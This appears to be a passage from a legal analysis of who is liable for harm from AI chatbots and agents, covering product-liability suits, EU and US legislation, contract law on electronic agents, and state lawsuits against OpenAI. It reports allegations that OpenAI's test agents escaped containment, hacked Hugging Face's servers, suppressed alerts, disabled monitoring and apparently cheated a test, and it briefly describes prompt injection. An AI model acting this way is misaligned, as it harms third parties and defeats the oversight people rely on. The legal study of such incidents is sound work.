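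Conway also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker. Garcia had alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google had helped integrate its technology into the app. By the same reasoning, when one company's agent runs on another company's model, the model's developer might be liable if the model itself was defective, or if the developer played a substantial part in an integration that made the agent defective. The developer would not be liable just for publishing similar technology for anyone to use.

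Conway, like the court in the Porsche case, was ruling at the stage when a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so she did not decide whether Character.AI was defective or had caused Setzer's death. She did call the app a product for some purposes, so Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* understates her ruling when it describes the question of whether the chatbot was a product as still open. But one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

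The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court reached the merits, and did not publish the terms. Law professor Goldman (2025) had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early rulings might give plaintiffs "false hope". A settlement can be worth a great deal to a family, but it creates no precedent, so future victims will have to argue the same points again.

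### Suits against OpenAI and Google

Many similar cases are now pending against OpenAI. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the lawyers' motion, which describes eight of the cases. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

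Coordination puts similar lawsuits before one judge to avoid duplicated work. Coordinating these lawsuits did not decide that ChatGPT is a product, despite the name of the proceeding. The best-known case concerns the death of Adam Raine, who was 16. According to Mondaq, as of February 2026 the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed him a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it had caused his death.

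Some of the cases involve people harmed by a user, so they are closer to the cases that third-party victims of agents might bring. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. A state suit concerns her death, and a federal suit concerns his. Both include strict liability claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to stop the federal case in favour of the state one. Courthouse News reports that he accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law, but his ruling was about which court should hear the dispute.

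The same day, a judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended. His former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn. The order was to last only until a hearing on 6 May and did not decide those claims. Unlike damages, though, it gave a third-party victim some protection before any further harassment.

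In September 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. A similar dispute is likely when someone deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime, but the First Amendment argument will be weaker if the agent itself carried out part of the crime.

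Plaintiffs continue to file new suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five by private plaintiffs and eight by state attorneys general in one week of October. Google faces what appears to be the first wrongful death case over its Gemini chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. Their claim is closer to a future agent case than the suicide cases are, because it concerns a task that the system allegedly performed badly.

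The suits have not yet shown that existing product law compensates victims, though their number shows that lawyers think the claims are worth bringing. The only finding of liability described here, in *K.G.M.*, was for negligence and concerned social media. The other rulings let claims proceed, decided which court would hear a case, or gave temporary protection.

### The European Union's new directive

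European Union Directive 2024/2853, adopted in October 2024, defines software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Its preamble names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent can be liable for defects in it.

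A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after its release. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise later from updates it controls, or from its failure to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.

The directive also helps victims prove their claims. Suppose the patient in the hospital example lived in Germany. Once she had presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. This is a bigger change in much of Europe than it would be in the United States, where parties to a lawsuit can already demand each other's documents.

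The court would have to presume that the agent was defective if the developer refused to disclose the evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the agent was defective and the claimant's injury was typical of that defect, the court would also presume causation. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, she would need to show only that a defect or a causal link was likely. The developer could try to rebut any of these presumptions.

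Manufacturers also have a defence in most cases if they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. Member states may limit this defence. It could matter when an agent behaves in a wholly new way, which no longer includes hacking.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used the property only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the victim used the data for professional purposes at all. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create liability under it, and only individuals can claim. A European company in Hugging Face's position therefore could not claim under the directive, and neither could someone who merely lost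 a place in a class. Both would have to rely on national law.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

According to Constantin, Europe chose in February 2025 to rely on product liability. That month the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove.

The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and lending. If a company refused, the court could presume that it had failed to take the required care. If a victim showed fault, and the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system, the court could also presume that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. The proposal did not create strict liability, and defendants could rebut both presumptions.

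Its main advantage was that it would have helped victims whom the product directive leaves out. Businesses could have used it, as could people who suffered discrimination or financial loss, wherever national law already allowed them to claim. It would also have applied to deployers. A company whose systems an agent had entered might have found it easier to prove causation, but would still have had to prove that someone was at fault.

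The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the EU's legislators. Critics had argued that the EU's AI Act and the new product directive made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of it, objected that withdrawal would leave the law uncertain and benefit large technology companies. The gaps in the product directive support his point about uncertainty, because claims outside the directive still depend on 27 national systems of fault liability.

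### American bills that declare AI a product

In the United States, a New Jersey bill, A5607, would expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims. Legislators introduced it on 5 October 2026, and an Assembly committee approved it two weeks later, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. EPIC, a privacy group, helped write a model bill, and supporters say A5607 is based on it. A law about chatbots might not cover an agent that works without talking to anyone.

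In September 2025, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced a broader federal bill, the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*, or AI LEAD Act. It would treat every AI system as a product, including systems that take actions. Victims could sue a developer in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care.

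The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not avoid a claim by arguing that it never designed its agent to hack. The table compares the bill's other main provisions with typical state law.

| Issue | State law today | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is a product | Courts disagree | Yes |
| Proof of defective design | Many states require a reasonable alternative design; California often does not | Requires one for claims of careless design, unless the design is manifestly unreasonable |
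| Harm covered | Mainly physical injury and damage to other property | Also financial and reputational injury and some emotional harm |
| Contract terms limiting liability | Often valid between businesses | Unenforceable if they waive rights or limit liability unreasonably |
| Businesses that supply or use AI made by others | Many states hold every commercial seller strictly liable | Usually liable only if they modify or misuse the system, or if the developer cannot be sued or cannot pay |
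| Time limit for suing | Often two or three years | Four years after the victim discovers, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause |

Most of these provisions extend liability rather than create exemptions from it. In states where judges already treat AI systems as products, the bill would clarify the law more than change it, but coverage of financial loss would be new almost everywhere. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment even if the harm happened earlier. Opponents of the added liability say it could stifle innovation and deter startups, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

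The bill is narrower than state law in a few places. A plaintiff in California can sometimes win without proposing an alternative design, and a developer might argue that the federal requirement to propose one overrides this. The argument would probably fail, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict and lets states enforce stronger protections with the same aims.

Deployers get more protection. Carelessly leaving an agent unsupervised is not modification or intentional misuse, so a court would normally dismiss a hospital that did this from the federal case if the developer could pay. The patient could still sue the hospital for negligence under state law, because the dismissal rule covers only claims under the bill.

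Hugging Face might not benefit. The title of Section 101 refers to harm to businesses, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. The design test also concerns the product "at the time of sale or distribution", so it would be hard to apply to a research model that OpenAI never released.

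## Contracts made by AI agents and responsibility for those who act for you

When an AI agent buys the wrong thing, the loss is usually purely financial, and negligence and product liability law seldom compensate losses of that kind. Contract law routinely deals with them, and courts accepted long ago that a contract can bind someone who never looked at it. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by setting it up ready to take money. The customer accepts by putting the money in, so a contract can form without the owner knowing about that transaction.

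### Electronic agents

The main American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Its definition of an "electronic agent" includes any computer program that someone uses to act "without review or action by an individual", which easily covers today's AI agents. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other or with a human, even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or read the terms.

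Under Section 9, an order is attributable to a person or company if it was their act. The official comments extend this to orders placed by their electronic agent, which is treated as a tool. The drafters assumed that software could only follow its preset programming. They foresaw that AI might one day learn from experience, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if it did.

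Under a similar rule in the federal E-SIGN Act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act doesn't define when an action is attributable. The question is least settled in New York, whose own electronic signature law does not mention electronic agents, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the US law firm Proskauer.

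Other countries can borrow from the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Unlike UETA, it expressly covers systems that may respond differently to the same input, as most AI agents do. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes an agent's action to whoever uses the agent for that purpose. An unexpected result alone does not change this. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

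The claim that existing law already covers AI agents is therefore strong for forming contracts. But some of that strength comes from UETA and E-SIGN, which legislatures wrote specifically for automated dealing before modern AI agents existed. These statutes exempted nobody. They mainly removed the argument that a contract fails because no human agreed to it, and left the rest to ordinary contract law.

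### An order for 1,000 boxes instead of 10

Suppose a café owner tells an agent to order 10 boxes of coffee filters at $20 each, and the agent orders 1,000, so the bill is $20,000 instead of $200. Section 9 attributes the order to the owner, so the fact that the agent placed it is not a defense.

UETA's section 10 gives the owner little protection from this error, and less than if the owner had mistyped the order. An owner who typed 1,000 by mistake on an automated website that gave no chance to correct it could cancel. The owner would have to tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the boxes and not have used them. The seller's terms could not take this right away. But the right covers only errors that a human makes, and the official comments leave software errors mostly to the general law of mistake.

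The drafters were thinking of a human buyer dealing with a seller's machine, and they wanted to encourage sellers to add confirmation screens. When the buyer uses an AI agent, a confirmation screen may appear, but only the agent will see it.

Section 10 can still help if the owner and the seller agreed on a procedure for catching errors. For example, if the seller promised to text the owner about any order above 100 boxes but didn't, the owner can cancel, provided the owner followed the procedure and the text would have exposed the error.

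Without such an agreement, the result depends on the law of mistake. In most US states, a party who alone made a serious mistake about a basic assumption of the contract can get out of the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing it would be unconscionable. A party who accepted the risk of the mistake cannot.

If the café had ordered 10 boxes a month for years, the seller would have had good reason to suspect an error. The owner could probably cancel, and the seller would bear its own wasted costs. If the seller supplied wholesalers and had never dealt with the café, an order for 1,000 might look ordinary. The contract would probably stand, because a court could find that someone who lets an agent buy unsupervised accepts the risk. An owner who refused delivery might owe less than the full $20,000. If the seller resold the boxes for $18 each, its loss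 would be $2,000 plus expenses.

The Model Law has an optional article that leads to much the same result. Under it, the seller may not rely on the order if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. As people learn what mistakes agents make, owners will find it harder to show that they could not reasonably have expected one.

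Businesses that trade regularly can settle these questions in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted standard terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not yet adopted the terms in May 2026.

### *Quoine v. B2C2*

If the seller uses software too, there may be no human on either side who could have noticed the mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using its own software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but neglected to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's orders. Orders ran short, and the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay what they had borrowed, so it automatically bought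 ether for them at the best price available.

B2C2 offered the best price. It had programmed its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few orders, while the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades at roughly 250 times the market rate, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

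Four of the five judges held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output) and had worked as designed. The majority therefore examined the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, from when he wrote the code until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so the defence of mistake failed.

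Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2's director had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

*Quoine* is good authority, at least in Singapore, that two programs can make a very valuable contract with nobody watching. It does not settle how the law of mistake applies to AI agents, because the majority limited its test to deterministic programs. Nobody at the company that trained a seller's agent would have considered an order for coffee filters, so if a court looked only at the programmers' knowledge, the seller could keep almost any bargain that its staff had not noticed in time. Mance's test suits AI agents better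 because it does not depend on anyone having foreseen the sale, although it makes automated contracts less certain. UNCITRAL reports that the drafters of the Model Law considered a rule on whose state of mind counts but left the matter to judges.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company can also lose money because of what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that said they could not apply after travelling.

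Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights that would have cost $979.48 at the reduced rate. The tribunal awarded the $650.88 difference plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. It called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and it found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

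The case is narrower than lawyers often suggest when they cite it as proof that companies answer for their AI. Moffatt won because the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its information, not because the chatbot had made a contract or was legally the airline's agent. The airline owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, whereas a stranger who loses only money usually has no such claim. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but failed because it had not produced them, so the tribunal never decided whether they would have protected it. Courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decisions. The case also involved a chatbot that had only answered a question and had not booked, bought or changed anything.

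### Human agents and employees

Companies are normally liable for what their human representatives tell customers, so Air Canada was asking for better treatment than it would have had with a call centre. Applying the rules on human representatives to AI agents has some appeal.

A human agent can make a contract for someone else, the principal, in two main ways. The agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told or allowed the agent to do. The agent has apparent authority when the principal's behavior leads the other party reasonably to believe that the agent has permission. Suppose the café owner sends an assistant to buy 10 boxes, and the assistant orders 1,000. The assistant had actual authority for only 10. The seller can hold the owner to the larger order only if the owner made it look permitted, perhaps by paying for similar orders before. Otherwise the seller can sue the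 assistant, because people who claim to act for someone else implicitly promise that they have the authority.

An AI agent cannot be sued, so the seller would lose that remedy. The café owner might do better under these rules than under UETA, which treats the agent as a tool and attributes the whole order to the owner. The difference may be small in practice, because an owner who gives an agent the café's account and payment card has probably made its orders look authorized.

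Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. This rule, called vicarious liability, generally does not apply to independent contractors. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain why AI agents do not fit the legal model. The relationship between principal and agent requires the consent of both, and an AI system cannot genuinely consent. Vicarious liability also requires a wrong by the employee, and software cannot commit a wrong because it owes nobody a legal duty.

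Gabison and Xian nevertheless suggest that as agents become more autonomous, negligence combined with vicarious liability may suit them better than product liability. A court could ask whether the same act would be a wrong if a human did it, and then treat the deployer as the employer. This would greatly help Hugging Face, which would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI had been careless. But OpenAI could reply that employers are liable only for what employees do as part of their job. The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on OpenAI's own test, and an employee who did that would hardly be serving the employer.

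The proposal is harder to defend when applied to consumers. The man who wanted a place in a fitness class would have to pay for his agent's hacking even if he had asked for nothing unlawful and had no reason to expect the hacking. Employers choose, train and discipline their staff, and most can insure against their mistakes. A consumer can do little of this with an agent that someone else trained.

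The rules on carelessly choosing or supervising staff need less adaptation, because they concern the principal's own negligence and do not require the agent to be a legal person. Gabison and Xian add that when one AI agent recruits others, a court would probably ask whether the company properly supervised the recruiting agent. But supervision is difficult when models mislead the people monitoring them.

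### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

Contracts can shift a loss away from the company that would otherwise bear it. A disclaimer denies responsibility for some kind of harm, a cap limits how much a party must pay, and an indemnity promises to cover someone else's losses. Proskauer expects courts to look first at the developer's terms of service when a user blames the developer for a bad purchase. The terms for early AI devices typically disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to indemnify the company.

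If the café owner pays $20 a month for the agent, and the terms cap the developer's liability at one year's fees, the owner can recover at most $240 from the developer for the loss on the filters. The owner may therefore bear nearly all of the loss even with a valid claim under ordinary law.

Third-party victims never agreed to these terms and are not bound by them, but the terms can still affect whether they get paid. Suppose a delivery company's agent destroys a stranger's database, and a court orders the company to pay for the $1 million loss. The company's contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at $50,000. If the company has only $300,000 of its own, it can pay the stranger at most $350,000, including the $50,000 from the developer. The stranger can sue the developer for the rest, and the cap does not limit that claim, but the stranger must show that the developer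 was also legally at fault or had supplied a defective product.

An indemnity from the delivery company would not prevent that second lawsuit either. The developer would still have to pay the stranger and then try to recover the money from a company that had none left.

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, either because a website hid them so well that the user never agreed to them, or because they are so one-sided, and were imposed so unfairly, that the court finds them unconscionable. Many US courts will not let a company use a contract to excuse its own gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Courts are much more willing to enforce a cap on financial loss between two businesses, so a deployer that signs a bad contract will probably be held to it.

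Proskauer raises the possibility of a developer designing an agent to favour retailers that pay the developer, even when they charge more. A court might be reluctant to enforce a disclaimer against a user whose agent had worked for someone else's benefit. Competition may also lead developers to offer users better terms. In 2023 major AI providers promised to protect customers against some copyright and other intellectual property claims over their systems' output.

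Liability caps and disclaimers weaken the argument that ordinary liability will keep developers careful if legislatures do not intervene. Even without an AI statute, a developer can often escape much of its liability to customers through a form they click through without reading.

### What the AI AGENT Act leaves open

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would limit this freedom for agents that consumers use on large online platforms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a US law firm, the companies providing these agents would have to follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and keep auditable records. Users could not waive these duties, even by accepting a provider's terms of service. The bill would also require platforms to let users delegate their access to an agent.

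The bill would not settle who pays for the coffee filters. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it does not address when an agent can legally commit its user to a contract, or how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when a properly registered agent does something its user never authorized. The provider in the café example might have broken its duty to follow instructions, and the Federal Trade Commission could seek penalties, but that would not decide whether the seller could still demand payment from the owner. Existing rules on unauthorized payments are an uncertain guide because they mainly deal with stolen cards and account details, but the owner gave the agent the card willingly.

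The bill also leaves open what happens after a prompt injection, in which someone plants text on a web page and an agent mistakes the text for its user's instructions. If the seller planted the text to get a larger order, the law of mistake or fraud should let the buyer cancel. If an outsider planted it and the seller had no reason to know, the buyer will probably have to pay under UETA.

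## Consumer-protection and public-nuisance suits by governments

A government can sue an AI developer even if the government itself has lost nothing. Bans on unfair or deceptive business practices and the law of public nuisance, both much older than AI agents, allow such suits without proof that anyone intended a crime. In 2026 ten states sued OpenAI, all partly over what it had said about safety.

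### Unfair or deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and private victims cannot sue under it. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

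The ban on unfairness can protect people who never dealt with the company. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let users create and send cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. The Ninth Circuit held the company liable after fraudsters used the site to draw on strangers' accounts. That reasoning could extend to a developer whose badly contained agents harm strangers. Hugging Face is a business rather than an ordinary consumer, so the FTC would probably have to stress the risk to people who use its platform.

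Johnson reports that some experts wanted the FTC to treat hacks by AI agents as unfair or deceptive practices, and to investigate and fine the developers. The FTC could investigate, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and can usually seek a fine only if the company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency cannot use its main injunction power to recover money for consumers. FTC action over the hacks was only a suggestion when Johnson wrote on 2 October.

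Federal enforcement also changes with the administration. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The agency set the order aside in December 2025, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

States have their own versions of section 5, and many let the attorney general seek penalties for a first violation. California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, the state can treat a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition. A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that the business lied or that anyone relied on what it said.

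Private plaintiffs can also use California's law, but only if they have lost money or property. They can win an injunction and the return of what the defendant took from them, but not damages. Hugging Face could not use the law to recover the cost of investigating the attack, because OpenAI never received that money.

Four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, seeking only an injunction. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several companies, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups may struggle to show that they lost money or property themselves, which a state attorney general does not have to show.

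### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a road or a river. The classic defendant is a factory that pollutes a river. The government must show that the defendant created the nuisance or helped to create it. The usual remedy is abatement, a court order to end the nuisance or pay to clean it up.

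A private victim can sue over a public nuisance only if it suffered a different kind of harm than the general public did. Hugging Face might qualify, because the agents broke into its servers, while most of the public faced only a risk.

California courts have applied nuisance law to companies that sold a dangerous product. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint inside old houses, and required proof that they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. The case settled in 2019 for $305 million. What OpenAI knew about its agents is therefore likely to matter in California's nuisance claim, even though the state need not prove criminal intent.

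### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's non-profit and for-profit arms, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco. The complaint's title cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. According to the state, the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI instead broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) identifies one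 of these policies as the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities, which called for continuous monitoring.

The state argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack because it knew that its models could hack and that they behaved unpredictably. It alleges that OpenAI removed the models' safeguards, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. In its complaint, the state rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

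The May and June warnings that OpenAI has acknowledged support the state on this point. The evidence about culture is harder to assess because the two sides dispute the company's motives. Foreseeability matters more to the nuisance claim, where it helps the state show that running the tests was unreasonable. It is not a formal element of deception, since a misleading statement about safeguards is deceptive even if nobody could have predicted an attack.

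The nuisance claim has two weak points. The attack on Hugging Face mainly affected one company, and attacking a private company's servers does not obviously interfere with a public right. The state replies that almost anything connected to the internet could be attacked next. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean the agent hacked anyone.

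The state must also show a continuing problem, because a court cannot abate something that has already ended. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint relies on OpenAI's more recent disclosures. In October the company said agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Headwaters Wire adds that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October.

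Neither the title nor the introduction of the complaint cites an AI-specific statute. One that might seem to apply is California's SB 53, which has required large AI developers to publish and keep safety commitments since January 2026. The state could treat a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice, but it can pursue deception and nuisance claims without it. The state may have put older law first because SB 53 deals mainly with catastrophic risks and the actual harm to Hugging Face was modest.

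California's suit against OpenAI is good evidence that existing law already covers harm done by AI agents. It also counts a little against the claim that AI statutes mainly create exemptions, since SB 53 did not stop the state from suing under older law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta making a similar point: "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple." But Bonta is the plaintiff's lawyer, and no judge has yet decided whether either law applies to a developer's internal tests.

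OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The first point is a poor legal defence, because a misleading statement is still misleading when competitors have the same problem. The second could help OpenAI more, since a judge is less likely to order changes a company has already made.

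A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) described a newsletter in which Bonta defended the decision to sue. It reported no response from the court or any other new step in the case.

### The power to demand records

Unlike most victims, a state attorney general can demand a company's records before suing. Headwaters Wire reports that Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and says the company "failed to substantially comply". According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

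A coalition of attorneys general from other states also sought answers from OpenAI, arguing that the attack showed a failure to test the technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The office says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI had not, so rules that apply only when a company releases a model might not have helped.

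The subpoena dispute shows that a state with broad power to investigate may still get little information quickly. But OpenAI has already given the state one important fact, the number of times the company lost control of its agents.

### What California could win

The state is seeking an injunction, abatement, the surrender of profits and civil penalties. Barmann also mentions monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not list them. Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law go to the state and the county, so Hugging Face would receive nothing from them.

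The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The table gives the maximum for the two named defendants under three ways of counting violations. The number of people in the last row is hypothetical.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action in the attack on Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
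| Each person who saw a misleading statement | 1 million | $5 billion |

In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based largely on how many misleading communications the company had circulated. If courts applied the same method to AI developers, the penalty would depend on how widely a company advertised safety, which may have little to do with how much damage its agents did. A developer that said almost nothing in public could pay a smaller penalty even if its agents did more harm.

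An injunction could do more to prevent future harm than a penalty. A judge could order OpenAI to close off its test environments or stop a test after certain alerts, which is close to what a regulator would do. But the order would have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a company to adopt a reasonable data-security programme, because the order did not explain what the company had to do. A California judge would need to turn "proper safeguards" into instructions that engineers could follow, and might have to revise them as the models changed.

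### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. PPC Land (2026) reports that the ten-count complaint relies on the state's deceptive-practices law, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida is seeking damages, an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

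The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over ChatGPT rather than over agents in a test. The office alleges in the complaint that OpenAI's false statements and careless launch of the product contributed to mass shootings, suicides and children's dependence on a machine that imitates compassion. When it announced the case, the office also accused OpenAI of playing down ChatGPT's dangerous errors.

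On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in them, because the states share lawyers. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They cite the company's statement that its app was suitable for children of 12 or 13 and its unfulfilled promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

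Deception law fits these cases better than it fits California's case against OpenAI. A parent who reads that an app is safe for a 13-year-old may let a child use it because of that statement. Few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker tests unreleased models, so OpenAI can argue that its promises about testing did not affect anyone's decisions. California's best answer may be that businesses and consumers care whether a company that handles their data can control its own software.

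The eight suits also mention agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes, and they cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face. Iowa goes furthest, with a separate count over testing autonomous agents. If several courts reach the question, they may disagree, since each state has its own statute and precedents. Developers would then have less certainty than under one federal rule, but a single loss for the states would not settle the matter everywhere.

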